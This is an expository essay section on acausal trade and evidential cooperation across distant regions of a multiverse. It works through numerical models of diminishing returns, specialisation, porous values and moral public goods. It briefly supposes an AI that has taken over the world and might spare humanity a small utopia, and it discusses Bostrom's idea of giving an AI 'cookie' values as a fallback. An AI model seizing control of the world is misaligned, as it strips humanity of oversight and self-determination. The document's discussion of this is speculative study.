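Treutlein's second version of the model uses logarithmic returns, under which each doubling of resources adds the same amount of utility. If a region has a billion units, half of them produce about 97 percent as much utility as all of them. An agent can therefore give away half its resources and lose very little utility, and if others do the same, it gets nearly the full utility from regions where it previously had nothing.

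Treutlein took this case from the engineer Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", a future that almost everyone would prefer to the present. In a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler asked what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources, and argued that fighting over them would make much less sense. A later article with the same title explains the reasoning using logarithmic utility. If two parties each hold half of everything and the total grows by 50 percent, a party that seizes 90 percent of the new total gains more than twice as much utility as it would from an equal division. If the total grows a thousandfold, seizing 90 percent increases that gain by less than a tenth, which is hardly worth risking a war.

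Those parties compete for a single pool of resources, whereas distant agents each have their own. In both cases, receiving a share at all matters far more than its size. The table applies Treutlein's formulas to three beliefs about how common the other type is.

| Believed frequency of the other type | Share given, square-root returns | Gain, square-root returns | Share given, logarithmic returns | Gain, logarithmic returns with a billion units |
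|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 41% | 50% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 10% | 5.4% | 25% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 9% |

Under logarithmic returns, the share that agents give equals their belief in the other type. As that belief falls, the gains shrink roughly in proportion.

The percentage gains under logarithmic returns depend partly on an arbitrary choice of zero point for utility. Treutlein's formulas set utility to zero when a value system receives one unit of resources. If a region has 100 such units instead of a billion, the gains in the first two rows fall to 70 and 17 percent. The choice of zero point doesn't affect the shares that agents give, so the shares are a better basis for comparing the two kinds of returns.

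Other shapes would allow even less cooperation than the square root. Treutlein draws one where the first small transfer takes almost nothing from the giver, but the terms then worsen so quickly that the agents barely trade. So we can't estimate the gains just from knowing that returns diminish.

### Sharing control of a region

An agent can also give some control over its region to people there who hold the other's values. A practical advantage is that these people already know what they want. The arithmetic is otherwise the same. Suppose two factions with square-root values each have an even chance of winning complete control of a region. That chance is worth 0.5 to each, while a guaranteed half would be worth 0.71. This is the 41 percent gain from the two-type model. It comes from sharing control within each region, so factions that swapped whole regions would gain nothing.

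Finnveden argues that ECL should make people care less about which universe-wide values win such a contest. Suppose a supporter of faction A can either fight faction B for influence or work on a goal both factions share, such as reducing a risk to everyone's survival. On some distant planet, a supporter of B probably faces the same choice with the roles reversed. If the supporter of A works on the shared goal, A loses a little influence at home. But that choice is evidence that the distant supporter of B will do the same, which would raise A's influence there. The losses and gains in influence tend to cancel, and both planets get more of what both factions want.

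How far they cancel depends on relative influence. Suppose that a unit of effort spent on fighting moves influence worth 1 from one faction to the other, and that the same effort spent on the common good is worth *h* to each. Without ECL, the supporter of A should fight whenever *h* is less than 1. Now let *r* be their relative influence over supporters of B, and let the two factions be equally large. For every supporter of A who stops fighting, the supporter should expect *r* supporters of B to stop. Faction A loses 1, regains *r*, and receives *h* × (1 + *r*) from the additional work on the common good. Stopping is therefore better if

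*h* > (1 − *r*) / (1 + *r*).

If relative influence is 1, any common good is better than fighting. If it is 0.5, the common good needs to be worth only a third as much as the influence at stake. If it is 0.1, the common good needs to be worth 0.82 times as much, so ECL changes the decision only when the two options were already close.

Finnveden gives another reason to care less about which faction wins. If faction B takes control and its civilisation later accepts ECL, that civilisation will have reason to benefit other universe-wide values, including A's. This applies only to values whose holders could accept such reasoning, and only to the extent that there are gains from trade. If both factions have linear values and equal abilities, B gains nothing by setting aside part of its region for A.

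Finnveden thinks the argument is sound but currently has little practical importance. The struggles he expects to matter most for the long-term future, such as those between AI companies or between the United States and China, don't seem to him to be mainly conflicts between universe-wide value systems. He does think the argument should make someone intent on spreading one doctrine, such as hedonistic utilitarianism, somewhat more willing to see other universe-wide values succeed.

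Finnveden reaches a similar conclusion about contests between civilisations. If humanity died out, aliens might eventually settle some of the space it would have occupied, and ECL gives humans some reason to value what those aliens would do there. Humans could then put slightly less effort into preventing their own extinction from causes other than AI, and take this as evidence that distant aliens whose neighbours share human values will do the same. But Finnveden would be surprised if ECL justified giving the values of random aliens more than half the weight humans give their own. On that view, even if aliens were certain to settle all of that space, human extinction would still destroy at least half of the space's value.

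A very small transfer of control could still matter a great deal to those who receive it. Finnveden suggests that an AI which had taken over the world, and which accepted ECL, might leave humanity a utopia the size of the solar system instead of killing everyone. This would be a minute fraction of the space the AI could reach. But ECL would give the AI a reason to do this only if it believed that some distant agents specifically want civilisations like ours to survive, and want this more than anything else the AI could do for them with the same resources.

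### Whether advanced agents' values have diminishing returns

Most production on Earth has diminishing returns, and economists usually assume this in their models. But if an advanced civilisation could arrange matter atom by atom, it might make the billionth copy of something as easily as the first, and its returns would stay constant until it ran out of matter.

Human preferences for money don't settle the question either, because they concern personal consumption, which distant agents can't provide. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* describes someone who lives on $100,000 a year and would care far more about doubling that income than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million. A logarithmic function assigns equal value to the two doublings, so returns to personal consumption may diminish even faster than the model assumes. Distant agents can help only with universe-wide values, and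 many people with such values are impartial. A total utilitarian, for example, counts a happy life equally wherever it is lived. This impartiality is why distant regions matter to a utilitarian, and it is also a reason to count the billionth happy life in one region as much as the first in another.

An agent could have preferences that treat each region separately. For example, it might want one great library in every region and see no value in adding a second. Such an agent would be an excellent partner, since a small effort in each region would satisfy it. But the preference seems contrived, and others would have trouble guessing that anyone held it.

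Diminishing returns are more plausible when opportunities run out, whatever the agent's tastes. A region has only so much suffering to relieve and so many species to preserve. Even if an agent cares equally about every instance of suffering, the first units of resources may relieve the most. The gain from an exchange then depends on how much of the problem the other party would have left unsolved. In the example with two regions, the agent who wanted happy lives had ignored the suffering around it. Most agents who value happiness would already have relieved much of that suffering for their own reasons, so a partner who cares about suffering would gain less from the exchange.

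An agent that doesn't know which kind of values its partners have can limit its risk by offering little. If the recipient's values have square-root returns, 1 percent of a region's resources produces 10 percent of the value that the whole region could provide. A giver with linear values loses only 1 percent of the value it could have produced, though a recipient with linear values also gains only 1 percent.

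## Producing what one's own region makes cheaply

The paperclip queen and the staple king gained nothing by swapping because steel could be turned into paperclips and staples equally well in both universes. If the universes differed in what they made well, both rulers could gain, even though neither ruler's values have diminishing returns.

Suppose each ruler has 120 units of resources and faces these costs.

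| | Units for one paperclip | Units for one staple |
|---|---|---|
| Queen's universe | 4 | 2 |
| King's universe | 3 | 6 |

Without cooperation, the queen makes 30 paperclips and the king makes 20 staples. If they switch, she makes 60 staples and he makes 40 paperclips. The queen gets 10 more paperclips than before and the king gets 40 more staples, though the paperclips are now all in his universe and the staples all in hers.

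Each ruler has a comparative advantage in the good the other values, meaning that they give up less of the alternative good to make it than the other ruler would. The queen gives up half a paperclip for every staple she makes, while the king would give up two paperclips. Her leverage is therefore 2, since she can make two staples for every paperclip she gives up. The king's leverage is also 2, since he can make two paperclips for every staple he gives up, so the product of their leverages is 4. When these rates are constant, as they are here, the product exceeds 1 exactly when each ruler has a comparative advantage in what the other values.

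The king and queen can both gain even if his universe is no better than hers at making anything. Suppose everything there takes four times as many units to make, so that he can make only 5 staples or 10 paperclips. A complete switch would now leave the queen with 10 paperclips instead of 30. But she could use 20 of her units to make 10 staples, giving up 5 paperclips, while he uses all of his to make 10 paperclips. She would then have 35 paperclips instead of 30, and he would have 10 staples instead of 5.

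Here the last unit given achieves as much as the first, so a worthwhile exchange stays worthwhile until one side has nothing left to convert. With diminishing returns, leverage would fall as agents gave more, and they would stop partway. The difference in productivity still has to make up for weak correlation. In a large world where relative influence is one half on each side, the leverages must multiply to more than 4, so the rulers in the table would only break even. If each universe could make a thousand times as much of the other ruler's good as of its own ruler's, the product would be a million, and the exchange would be worthwhile as long as relative influence on each side stayed above one thousandth.

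In ordinary trade, two countries whose people want both goods can gain from any difference in relative costs, because each can export the good it is relatively better at making and import the other. The queen and king can't ship anything, so a difference helps them only if each one's universe has the advantage in making what the other wants. If the queen's universe had the advantage in paperclips, she would already be making them, and the two would have nothing to exchange. If chance alone decided who ruled which universe, the difference would help them half the time.

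### What could make regions differ

The most dramatic differences would come from physics. In *Universes can specialize* (April 2026), Zach Stein-Perlman expects many universes to be so unlike ours that they contain no atoms, and some of them to be far better at producing what a given person values. Nobody knows what such universes could make. One reader thought that, of the things our universe might be better or worse at producing than others, the most plausible was a high density of independently evolved intelligent species.

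Regions with the same physics can still contain different materials. One agent may have a lot of empty space, while another may live near dense sources of energy such as black holes. These differences probably matter less to a civilisation that spreads very far. In the standard cosmological model, matter has almost the same average density everywhere on scales above a few hundred million light-years, and the observable universe is about 93 billion light-years across. Two civilisations that each settled a large part of a volume that size would have nearly the same mix of materials.

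An agent's neighbours can also affect what it can easily provide. An agent surrounded by quarrelling civilisations has opportunities to promote peace or protect a threatened culture. An agent alone in its region lacks those opportunities, but it can fill the space with some product without getting in anyone's way.

An agent's opportunities also depend on when it exists. A civilisation about to build its first advanced AI can influence what that AI will value, which a civilisation near the end of its usable energy can no longer do. Bostrom's *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014) describes an AI that values things more the earlier they come into existence. Such an AI would offer more in trade to AIs that arose before it, since it cannot build anything in its own past. An AI that preferred later times would have less reason to trade, because it could save its resources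 and wait. Bostrom warns that an AI that valued earlier things exponentially more might become obsessed with very improbable partners from extremely early epochs.

For people today, the differences are mostly in talent, position and knowledge. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a post from the Center on Long-Term Risk (MSR is an older abbreviation for ECL), says that estimating one's advantages over agents in unknown parts of the multiverse seems hopeless. It suggests that comparing oneself with other people on Earth looks much easier and would achieve about as much. People can also acquire an advantage. Someone who studies the priorities of a rare value system will soon be better placed to serve it than almost anyone else.

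### A universe full of "diamonds"

Stein-Perlman considers what these differences imply for how people should use distant galaxies once they can settle them. Suppose people reflect on their values and end up with utility functions that are linear, at least above some low threshold. He argues that they should simulate other universes, find out what the cooperators there value, and make the good that our universe is best at making for the whole group, instead of filling the galaxies with whatever they themselves value most. He calls this good "diamonds". If acausal cooperation goes well, he expects our universe to consist mostly of diamonds, even if hardly anyone here wants them.

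Diamond-lovers need not be the ones who benefit us in return. Our universe would make diamonds because they would earn us the most credit with the cooperators as a whole, and that credit could go toward making the goods we prefer wherever in the multiverse they take the fewest resources to produce. The diamonds might vary, either because some agents value variety or because different parts of the universe suit different products. Stein-Perlman also allows for an exception in which 10 percent of universes are dramatically better than the rest at producing most goods. The other 90 percent might then serve unusual preferences, such as a wish for an entire small universe to be used in some particular way. This is similar to the case of the poorer king, who could still offer something useful although his universe was worse at making everything.

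Stein-Perlman credits Nguyen and Aldred with the underlying idea that universes have different comparative advantages. He asked several experts about his conclusion and got fairly favourable replies, which he describes as off the cuff. Anthony DiGiovanni had the impression that people working on acausal trade already accepted it, or at least treated specialisation as the default policy, though other economic considerations might justify departing from it. Another expert had not fully considered the conclusion.

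Emery Cooper found it plausible that universes with different physical laws should specialise a great deal. But she also expected several other things to matter: values that take few resources to satisfy, a preference for variety within each universe, and goods that serve several value systems at once. Variety might take fairly few resources to provide, so a universe could be mostly diamonds by volume while much of the benefit it gave others came from the small remainder. Cooper's reply leaves Stein-Perlman's claim about how a universe's resources would be used largely intact, but casts doubt on how much we can infer from it about the gains.

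### When agents already suit their regions

Specialisation requires agents to live in regions that are relatively bad for producing what they value. There is reason to expect the opposite, because an agent's surroundings help shape what it wants. Creatures that evolved in a universe where some structure forms easily may come to value that structure, while creatures elsewhere never think of it. The queen would then tend to live where paperclips are relatively easy to make. If we swap the two rulers in the cost table, the product of their leverages is a quarter, and they would have nothing to trade even with perfect correlation.

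CLR notes that people often have a comparative advantage in work their own value system favours, because they are more motivated to do it and know more about which parts of it matter. For example, someone who has spent twenty years reducing animal suffering is probably not the best person to promote great art.

This objection could remove most of the gains, but only if values closely fit the regions where they arise. Evolution fits creatures to their small local environment, and a planet's surface may be a poor guide to what its galaxy could produce most efficiently on a large scale. Creatures also often prize what is scarce around them. If people love gold partly because it is scarce, a universe with plenty of gold could serve them better than their own. Values that come from abstract reasoning, such as a total utilitarian's concern for all happy lives, may have little to do with local conditions.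 Nobody has observed another universe's inhabitants, so it is hard to tell which of these tendencies is stronger.

A reader of Stein-Perlman's essay raised a related doubt, using a formula from statistical physics for how likely different societies are to exist. He assumed that societies whose members are better rewarded are more common. A society that makes only what others want gives up rewards at home, so he concluded that completely specialised societies will be very rare. The formula equally allows less-rewarded societies to be more common, but he set that possibility aside because it seemed misanthropic. Even if he is right about how societies arise, a society could flourish first and specialise once it had secured its region, when no rival could take advantage of the change.

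### A market or a shared utility function

Oesterheld and Treutlein both recommend that all cooperators maximise the same weighted sum of utilities, which is less like a market than the terms "trade" and "credit" suggest. Stein-Perlman acknowledges that comparative advantage may then not matter, especially if the shared function is close to linear.

Suppose both rulers adopt a compromise utility function that counts one paperclip as much as one staple. In the queen's universe, four units make two staples or one paperclip, so she makes staples. In the king's, six units make two paperclips or one staple, so he makes paperclips. This is the same division of labour as before, but each ruler needed to know only their own costs and the shared weights.

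The comparison between universes matters when the agents choose the weights. If a staple counted more than twice as much as a paperclip, both universes would make only staples and the queen would get nothing. If it counted less than half as much, both would make only paperclips and the king would get nothing. With any weights between these limits, each universe specialises. So if the agents choose weights that benefit everyone, as Treutlein recommends, a linear compromise function leads these two rulers to specialise just as a market would.

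The two approaches can still differ over who gets what. In a market, the poorer king can offer at most 10 paperclips, so the queen will never give up more than 10 paperclips to make staples for him. But Stein-Perlman suggests that agents might honour deals they would have made before learning which universe they would live in. Such a deal could give more to people in poor universes, or to people whose values can use very large amounts of resources especially well. CLR is sceptical that humans could cooperate on these terms. Someone who agrees to such a deal because they expect to gain from it cannot treat their own agreement as evidence that agents with worse prospects will agree too.

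Setting weights so that everyone gains also affects which opportunities an agent should take. Some value systems are hard to help from almost any location, so a fair compromise has to give them extra weight. CLR argues that when an agent is in one of the few places where it can help such a value system a great deal, doing so is especially important, even if another project would please more cooperators.

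CLR illustrates how this could go wrong with two invented groups. "Straightforwardists" have priorities that most cooperators share. "Complicatedists" have unusual priorities and gain little or nothing from the popular projects. Suppose the Complicatedists work on a popular project anyway, trusting that agents elsewhere will notice and use rare chances to help them. If they never look for such chances to help other neglected values, their own behaviour is evidence that nobody else is looking either. CLR therefore considers specialisation riskier than working on goals an agent shares with others. Specialisation may yield larger gains, but the task an agent does best may be worthless or even harmful by its own standards. If the agent has misjudged how others will act, it will have given up its own priorities for nothing.

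### Values that are cheap to satisfy everywhere

Some agents would be easy to help whatever their partners' regions are like. Suppose one region in a million belongs to agents whose only goal is for as many regions as possible to have at least one elephant, and keeping an elephant takes a trillionth of a region's resources. With cooperation, every region has an elephant instead of only theirs, and the elephant-lovers devote the rest of their own regions to everybody else's values.

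If they divide this evenly, each of the other agents gives up a trillionth of a region and receives about a millionth of one, which is a million times as much. This still adds almost nothing to the whole region each agent already controls. The elephant-lovers get a million times as much of what they want. This fits Cooper's expectation that easily satisfied values will matter a lot for the total benefit of cooperation while using few resources.

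Bostrom calls a value of this kind porous. It concerns a very large volume, but satisfying it in any one part takes few resources, which leaves plenty for other values. He proposed giving an AI porous values as a fallback in case humans could not work out how to give it the values they wanted. The AI might want each Hubble volume, a region about the size of the observable universe, to contain at least one "cookie", such as a particular one-megabyte file. It could not make distant cookies itself, so it would have a reason to give alien AIs some influence over its actions in exchange for making them. If some of those aliens cared about the civilisations that build AIs, they might use that influence to help humans, whom the local AI would know far more about than they did.

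Bostrom's formula shows how much the AI might trade away. Let *U*₁ be its main goal, here the number of paperclips it makes, and let *U*₂ be the fraction of independently created alien AIs that make a cookie. When *U*₁ is positive, its total utility is, apart from a tiny extra term,

*U*₁ × (1 + γ × *U*₂),

where γ sets the importance of cookies. Bostrom takes γ to be 0.1 and gives the AI 100 billion galaxies. If no alien AI has made a cookie and 1 percent of them start to, the expression in brackets rises from 1 to 1.001. The AI should therefore be willing to give up about a thousandth of its galaxies, or 100 million. Bostrom's own figure is a billion, which is ten times what his formula implies.

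He then assumes, pessimistically, that the alien AIs capture only 1 percent of the surplus, that only 1 percent of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values have only 1 percent of the influence over what these AIs do. Humans would still get a thousand galaxies on his figure, or a hundred on the corrected one, so the error makes little difference to his point that human interests could do well from a very small share. Whether the trade would happen at all is a much bigger uncertainty, since alien AIs would have to practise acausal trade and guess what kind of cookie to make.

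The exact wording of a porous value also matters. If the AI cared about the fraction of all Hubble volumes that contained cookies, and intelligent life were extremely rare, the aliens could hardly change that fraction and the AI would have no reason to offer them anything in return. If it cared about the fraction of all superintelligent AIs that made cookies, an alien AI could gain influence by making many copies of itself. Bostrom therefore counts only AIs that arose independently. Even then, an alien AI would benefit from preventing others from arising, though it would usually lack the power to do so.

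### The price of a cheap request

An agent who can fulfil such a request with very few resources may still gain little from doing so. Stein-Perlman imagines that Alice, in another universe, would give a great deal for a particular QR code to exist somewhere in ours. Any cooperator here could make the code, so they would compete by asking for less until the maker received only enough to cover the resources used. The maker would gain almost nothing, and Alice would gain more than if she had given a lot in return. Competition in this case changes who gets the gains without reducing their total.

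Trade can be more wasteful when the buyer wants something in every region. Bostrom's AI has a limited amount of influence to offer, so as more alien AIs make cookies, each one's share falls towards the value of the resources needed to make a cookie, and the suppliers' potential gains disappear. The same would happen with the elephants if elephant-lovers held only one region in a trillion. Each supplier would then get back about a trillionth of a region, which is what it takes to make an elephant. Bostrom's solution is to have the AI care only about cookies made by a limited number of the nearest alien AIs.

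A different problem arises when many AIs want the same type of cookie. Aliens may make the cookies anyway, so each AI can try to benefit without giving anything in return. Bostrom expects that little trade might then take place, and suggests that an AI could count only cookies made specifically to trade with it. AIs that reason evidentially have another reason to contribute, because an AI that leaves it to the others should expect similar AIs to do the same. This helps only to the extent that their decisions are correlated.

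High leverage doesn't guarantee an agent a large return on what it offers. A QR code takes almost no resources to make, so any one of its many possible suppliers can meet the whole demand. Diamond-lovers with linear values, however, can always use more diamonds, so an additional supplier doesn't make the others unnecessary. Meeting all the requests that take as few resources as a QR code might still leave nearly all of a universe available for something else.

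### Proofs and computations

A universe with abundant computing power could easily produce information, but whether this benefits a distant agent depends on what the agent wants the information for. Mathematicians who need a proof to build on gain nothing if someone completes it in a universe they cannot contact. They could simulate that universe and read the answer, but the simulation would have to include the work of finding the proof, so they would generally save nothing.

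A post on LessWrong gives an example of a good that works only when its parts are connected. An agent wants a network with as many named nodes as possible, where each node stores the names of all the others. A nearby partner could add nodes to the network, but a distant partner could only start a second one, whose nodes would not store the names in the first. A growing body of mathematics is similar if its value lies in people understanding how the results fit together.

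A computation can be a suitable good if someone values the fact that it takes place. A total utilitarian, for example, values a simulated happy life just as much whether or not anyone here learns about it. Someone might also want a proof of a theorem to exist somewhere, but a second copy would add nothing, and a large enough multiverse may already contain the first. The LessWrong post makes a similar point about values that count only unique flourishing humans, since very large numbers of people are likely to include identical copies. For such values, many universes specialising in the same product could duplicate one another's work.

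*Beyond Astronomical Waste*, another online essay, considers universes with so much computing power that they might support vastly more human lives than ours or perform infinitely many computations. It suggests that a total utilitarian might want to have traded away influence in this universe for influence in those. But size alone creates no comparative advantage. If a universe can make a million times as much of everything, its trade-offs between goods are the same as ours, and two agents with linear values have nothing to gain from swapping.

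Agents in universes of different sizes can gain from cooperating if they disagree about how much size matters. Suppose a large universe can support a million times as many lives as a small one. A total utilitarian would value the large universe as much as a million small ones, while someone who wants whole universes left untouched, and values every universe equally, would value it as much as one small universe. Utilitarians who control a thousand small universes could leave them all untouched in return for the use of one large universe, and each side would get a thousand times what it gave up, by its own values.

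If both agents instead want to fill universes with minds and disagree only about which kind, abundant computing power may make both kinds easier to produce by the same factor. A universe could then be far better than ours at producing everything either agent values and still have no comparative advantage.

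## Goods that serve several value systems at once

Two agents with linear values and identical regions can gain by making something they both value, though they gain nothing by making each other's favourite goods. Suppose $1 buys 1 unit of value for either agent, but could instead buy a joint good worth 0.75 units to each. A dollar spent on the joint good produces 1.5 units in total instead of 1. Values like these are combinable, meaning that pursuing them together takes fewer resources than pursuing them separately.

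An agent who buys the joint good gives up 0.25 units and benefits the other by 0.75, so its leverage is 3. If both agents can do this, the product of their leverages is 9. In a large world, a deal is then possible if each side's relative influence is above one third.

The same calculation works for any joint good that gives each agent a fraction *f* of the value it could get by spending the same resources on itself. Leverage is *f* / (1 − *f*). If both agents make only the joint good, each gets 2*f* times as much value as before.

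| Value of the joint good to each agent (*f*) | Leverage | Each agent's total, compared with no cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | the same |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.5 times |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.8 times |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1.98 times |

The leverage from a joint good has no upper limit, but cooperation can at most double what two agents had. A joint good that serves both agents very well therefore makes cooperation easy to justify, but doesn't make the gains very large.

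### Sharing the cost of a mind

Suppose one agent values only minds that experience athletic achievement, another values only minds that experience friendship, and each is indifferent to all other minds. They could each create a mind devoted to one experience, or they could create two minds that have both experiences, such as people who win a team sport with their closest friends.

Giving one mind both types of experience saves resources if most of the resources go into creating the mind. Say that a mind takes 8 units of resources and each type of experience takes 2 more. With 180 units, an agent can make 18 minds with only the experience it values or 15 minds with both. If it chooses the second option, it gives up 3 minds and the other agent gains 15, a leverage of 5. If a mind took 2 units and each experience took 8, the choice would be between 18 minds and 10, and leverage would be only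 1.25. Paperclips and staples are worse still, because steel used in a paperclip can't also be used in a staple.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a similar opportunity for whole societies. He imagines that, after much study of psychology and sociology, people discover that an intergalactic civilisation could realistically end up with only two sets of values. One type of society puts individual happiness first, and its members are often solitary. The other puts meaningful relationships first, and its members often suffer a great deal for love. The leader of the happy society could give people meaningful relationships without making them much less happy, but has little reason to do so. If the leader of the other society offered a deal in which each society spent 10 percent of its time on the other's values, both would benefit greatly. The same people can have both goods, so neither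 leader has to build a second society.

Stein-Perlman mentions in *Universes can specialize* that savings might also come from different goods using different inputs. If one agent's favourite product takes mostly metal and another's takes mostly energy, a region might produce nearly as much of both as it could of either alone.

### Values that do not combine

Combining fails when two agents want exactly opposite things. If one wants as many paperclips as possible and the other as few as possible, every paperclip helps one as much as it harms the other. Combining also fails when values are zero-sum in some other way, as when one agent wants a particular tile to be red and another wants it to be green. In both cases, one agent's gain is the other's loss, so the product of their leverages is 1.

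Agents with identical values have nothing to combine either, because trying to benefit each other would not change what they do. They might still gain by coordinating their work or sharing knowledge if they can communicate.

Cooperation is more promising between agents whose values are only partly opposed. Two people may disagree about how much happiness would make up for a given amount of suffering, but agree that less suffering and more happiness are both good. If each promotes the trade-off they favour, their efforts partly cancel out. They would do better to work on what they agree about. This is especially true of agents in separate regions, who are unlikely to compete for the same resources.

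### How much compromise goods matter

Stein-Perlman observes that discussions of acausal cooperation usually concentrate on compromise goods, but he thinks these goods matter less than specialisation between regions. Someone with flexible preferences might dislike suffering, or want all sentient beings to have fairly happy and meaningful lives without needing there to be many of them. That person could be content with many different uses of a galaxy, which leaves plenty of room for other values. Rigid preferences, such as wanting as many paperclips or as much happiness as possible, leave no such room. His intuition is that rigid preferences mostly can't be combined, though he acknowledges that others have the opposite intuition.

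He doesn't argue for this, but it is plausible. If one arrangement of matter produces the most happiness per unit of energy, adding art or friendship to it will probably use energy that could have produced more happiness. The best compromise might then be hardly better than dividing the region in half.

Cooper, who expects compromise goods to matter a lot, points out that many values concern groups of complex minds. Such values need some of the same resources, as in the example of athletes and friends, and they are often partly compatible. This is a good reason to expect compromise goods to save resources among agents who need complex minds anyway because they value things like friendship, achievement or freedom. It applies much less to an agent who wants only pleasure and could get the most of it from very simple minds. So the disagreement depends partly on what cooperators elsewhere tend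 to value, which nobody knows.

The gains from hybrid goods may be limited. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), a paper from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers a hedonist and a lover of freedom who each own a galaxy. Each could adjust their own society to suit the other's values as well. But even if both got 99.999 percent of the possible value from both galaxies, each would only have about twice as much value as before. To get a hundred times as much, people would need a hybrid good that was almost ideal for a hundred different value systems, and Forethought expects that such a good usually doesn't exist.

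Specialisation has no such limit, which supports Stein-Perlman's ranking if universes differ a lot in what can be made well in them. However, joint goods don't require regions to differ, so they would still help agents who already live where their favourite goods are easiest to make.

### Goods that everyone values a little

A joint good can be worth producing even if it is far from ideal for everyone, as long as enough agents value it. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves ("self-sims") or with "consensium", a good that everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Everyone values their own self-sims a thousand times as much as the same quantity of consensium and doesn't care about other people's self-sims.

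If they all make self-sims, each person gets one galaxy's worth of something they value highly. If they all make consensium, each gets a million galaxies' worth of something they value a thousandth as much, which is a thousand times better for everyone.

An owner who switches gives up almost a full unit of value and provides each other person with a thousandth of a unit, so no two of these people could have made this deal on their own. The switch is worthwhile only because a million people benefit from it at once.

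Forethought calls these moral public goods, a term it takes from Paul Christiano. People want them to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for them. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that poverty distressed him and that he would benefit equally from its relief whether he or someone else paid. He thought people might all be willing to contribute if everyone else did.

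Forethought's more detailed model has 10 billion people, $100 trillion in total wealth and three goods that each cost $1 per unit. A person's utility is

√*x* + 0.025 × *y* + 0.000000000005 × *g*,

where *x* is their spending on basic needs and comforts, *y* is their spending on self-sims, and *g* is everyone's combined spending on consensium. The first term has diminishing returns and the other two are linear.

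| | Basics | Self-sims | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person controls everything | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| Equal shares, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Equal shares, with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Without coordination, each person spends $400 of their $10,000 on basics, because beyond that point another dollar adds more utility through self-sims, at 0.025 per dollar. They spend the other $9,600 on self-sims. With coordination, each dollar a person gives to consensium comes with a dollar from everyone else, so it adds 10 billion × 0.000000000005, or 0.05, to that person's utility. This is twice what a dollar spent on self-sims adds. It is also more than another dollar of basics adds once a person has spent $100 on them, so everyone spends $100 on basics and $9,900 on consensium. Each person's utility rises from 260 to 505.

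In this model, people value self-sims 5 billion times as much as consensium, so consensium is worth buying only if more than 5 billion people take part. Forethought considers ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible.

### Why people would not pay voluntarily

Each galaxy owner would prefer that everyone else make consensium while they keep making self-sims. If one of the million owners makes self-sims instead of consensium, they lose a thousandth of a unit of value from consensium and gain a whole unit from self-sims. The same is true for every owner, so without some further arrangement they all make self-sims.

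One possible arrangement is an assurance contract, under which people pay only if enough others sign. If everyone must sign, a single refusal or mistake voids the contract, but if only 90 percent must sign, people have a reason to hope that others will sign without them.

Forethought models 1,000 people deciding whether to sign a contract to spend $1 each on consensium, which they value 1 percent as much as self-sims. The contract takes effect if at least 900 sign, and then gives each signer $9 worth of benefit for $1. In the equilibrium where everyone is equally likely to sign, each person has about an 89.5 percent chance of signing, and the contract succeeds only about a third of the time.

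Whether the contract succeeds depends heavily on how much people value consensium. With 100 million people who value it 0.1 percent as much as self-sims, the contract succeeds 99 percent of the time. If they value it 0.001 percent as much, the contract almost never succeeds, even though each signer would get $900 worth of benefit for $1. In other equilibria, exactly the required number of people sign, so every signature is essential, but people would first have to settle who will sign.

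Other mechanisms have similar problems. A contract could pay signers a small amount if it failed, but this would not deter people who hope it will succeed without them. Quadratic funding, which matches donations, needs money from an outside source. With advanced technology, people who expected someone to organise a deal might also alter their own minds so that they no longer cared about the good. The organiser would then leave them out, and the others would pay. If everybody did this, nobody would pay for the good.

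Forethought mainly reviewed one-round mechanisms and says one with several rounds might work. For now, it favours government taxation. No government can tax civilisations in regions it will never reach, so distant agents would need another motive to contribute.

### How ECL could supply the motive

Forethought argues that ECL could give agents a reason to buy consensium. If an agent spends a dollar on self-sims, this is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are spending on their own self-sims, which are worthless to the first agent unless the others are exact copies. If the agent spends the dollar on consensium, this is evidence that the others are buying consensium too, and the agent values all of it. This removes much of the reason to free-ride, as with Bostrom's AIs that all want the same type of cookie. Even a dictator who controlled all of Earth would have this reason to buy consensium,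 whereas in the model without ECL a dictator buys none.

The decision depends on how many correlated agents share the consensus value for each one that shares the idiosyncratic value, with each agent weighted by its correlation. Suppose there are *T* equally common kinds of agent. Each kind wants its own type of self-sim, and all of them value consensium a thousandth as much. Let *r* be an agent's relative influence over the other kinds. For each member of its own kind who switches to consensium, it should expect *r* members of each other kind to switch. In a large world, switching is worthwhile if

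1 + *r* × (*T* − 1) > 1,000.

With a relative influence of 1 percent, this requires about 100,000 kinds of agent. If there are a million kinds, the left side is about 10,000, and an agent expects ten times as much value from consensium as it gives up in self-sims. But if relative influence is only 0.01 percent, the left side is about 101 even with a million kinds, and agents should keep making self-sims.

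As with the clippers and staplers, a larger universe with the same mix of agents would not change this result. A greater variety of agents would change it, because agents that value the same good can make up for weak relative influence if there are enough different kinds of them.

Forethought suggests that the multiplier could be more than 10³⁰, though its authors disagree about the size because they disagree about how closely an agent's decision-making is tied to its idiosyncratic values. The multiplier is largest for people whose other goals concern only their own consumption, since nobody elsewhere shares those goals. They would have the strongest reason to switch, provided they care at least slightly about consensium in places they will never see.

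### Whether a better bargain changes what people buy

The model assumes that people will spend more on consensium when each dollar brings about more of it. Forethought acknowledges that people today don't seem to behave this way. They rarely give a much larger share of their income to charity after learning that charities are more effective than they thought. If people divide their spending in fixed proportions, neither coordination nor ECL will make them spend more on consensium.

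Finnveden similarly feels that learning how large the far future could be should already have made him about as unselfish as an abstract argument can, so ECL can do little more. This is only one person's reaction, but it conflicts with the prediction that ECL would lead even quite selfish people to spend nearly everything on shared goals.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives reasons to doubt that greater wealth would change people's behaviour by satisfying their personal wants. Self-interested wants may have no limit, since someone might consider 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as good as 1,000. The essay also estimates that the world's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or around 6 percent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 percent return.

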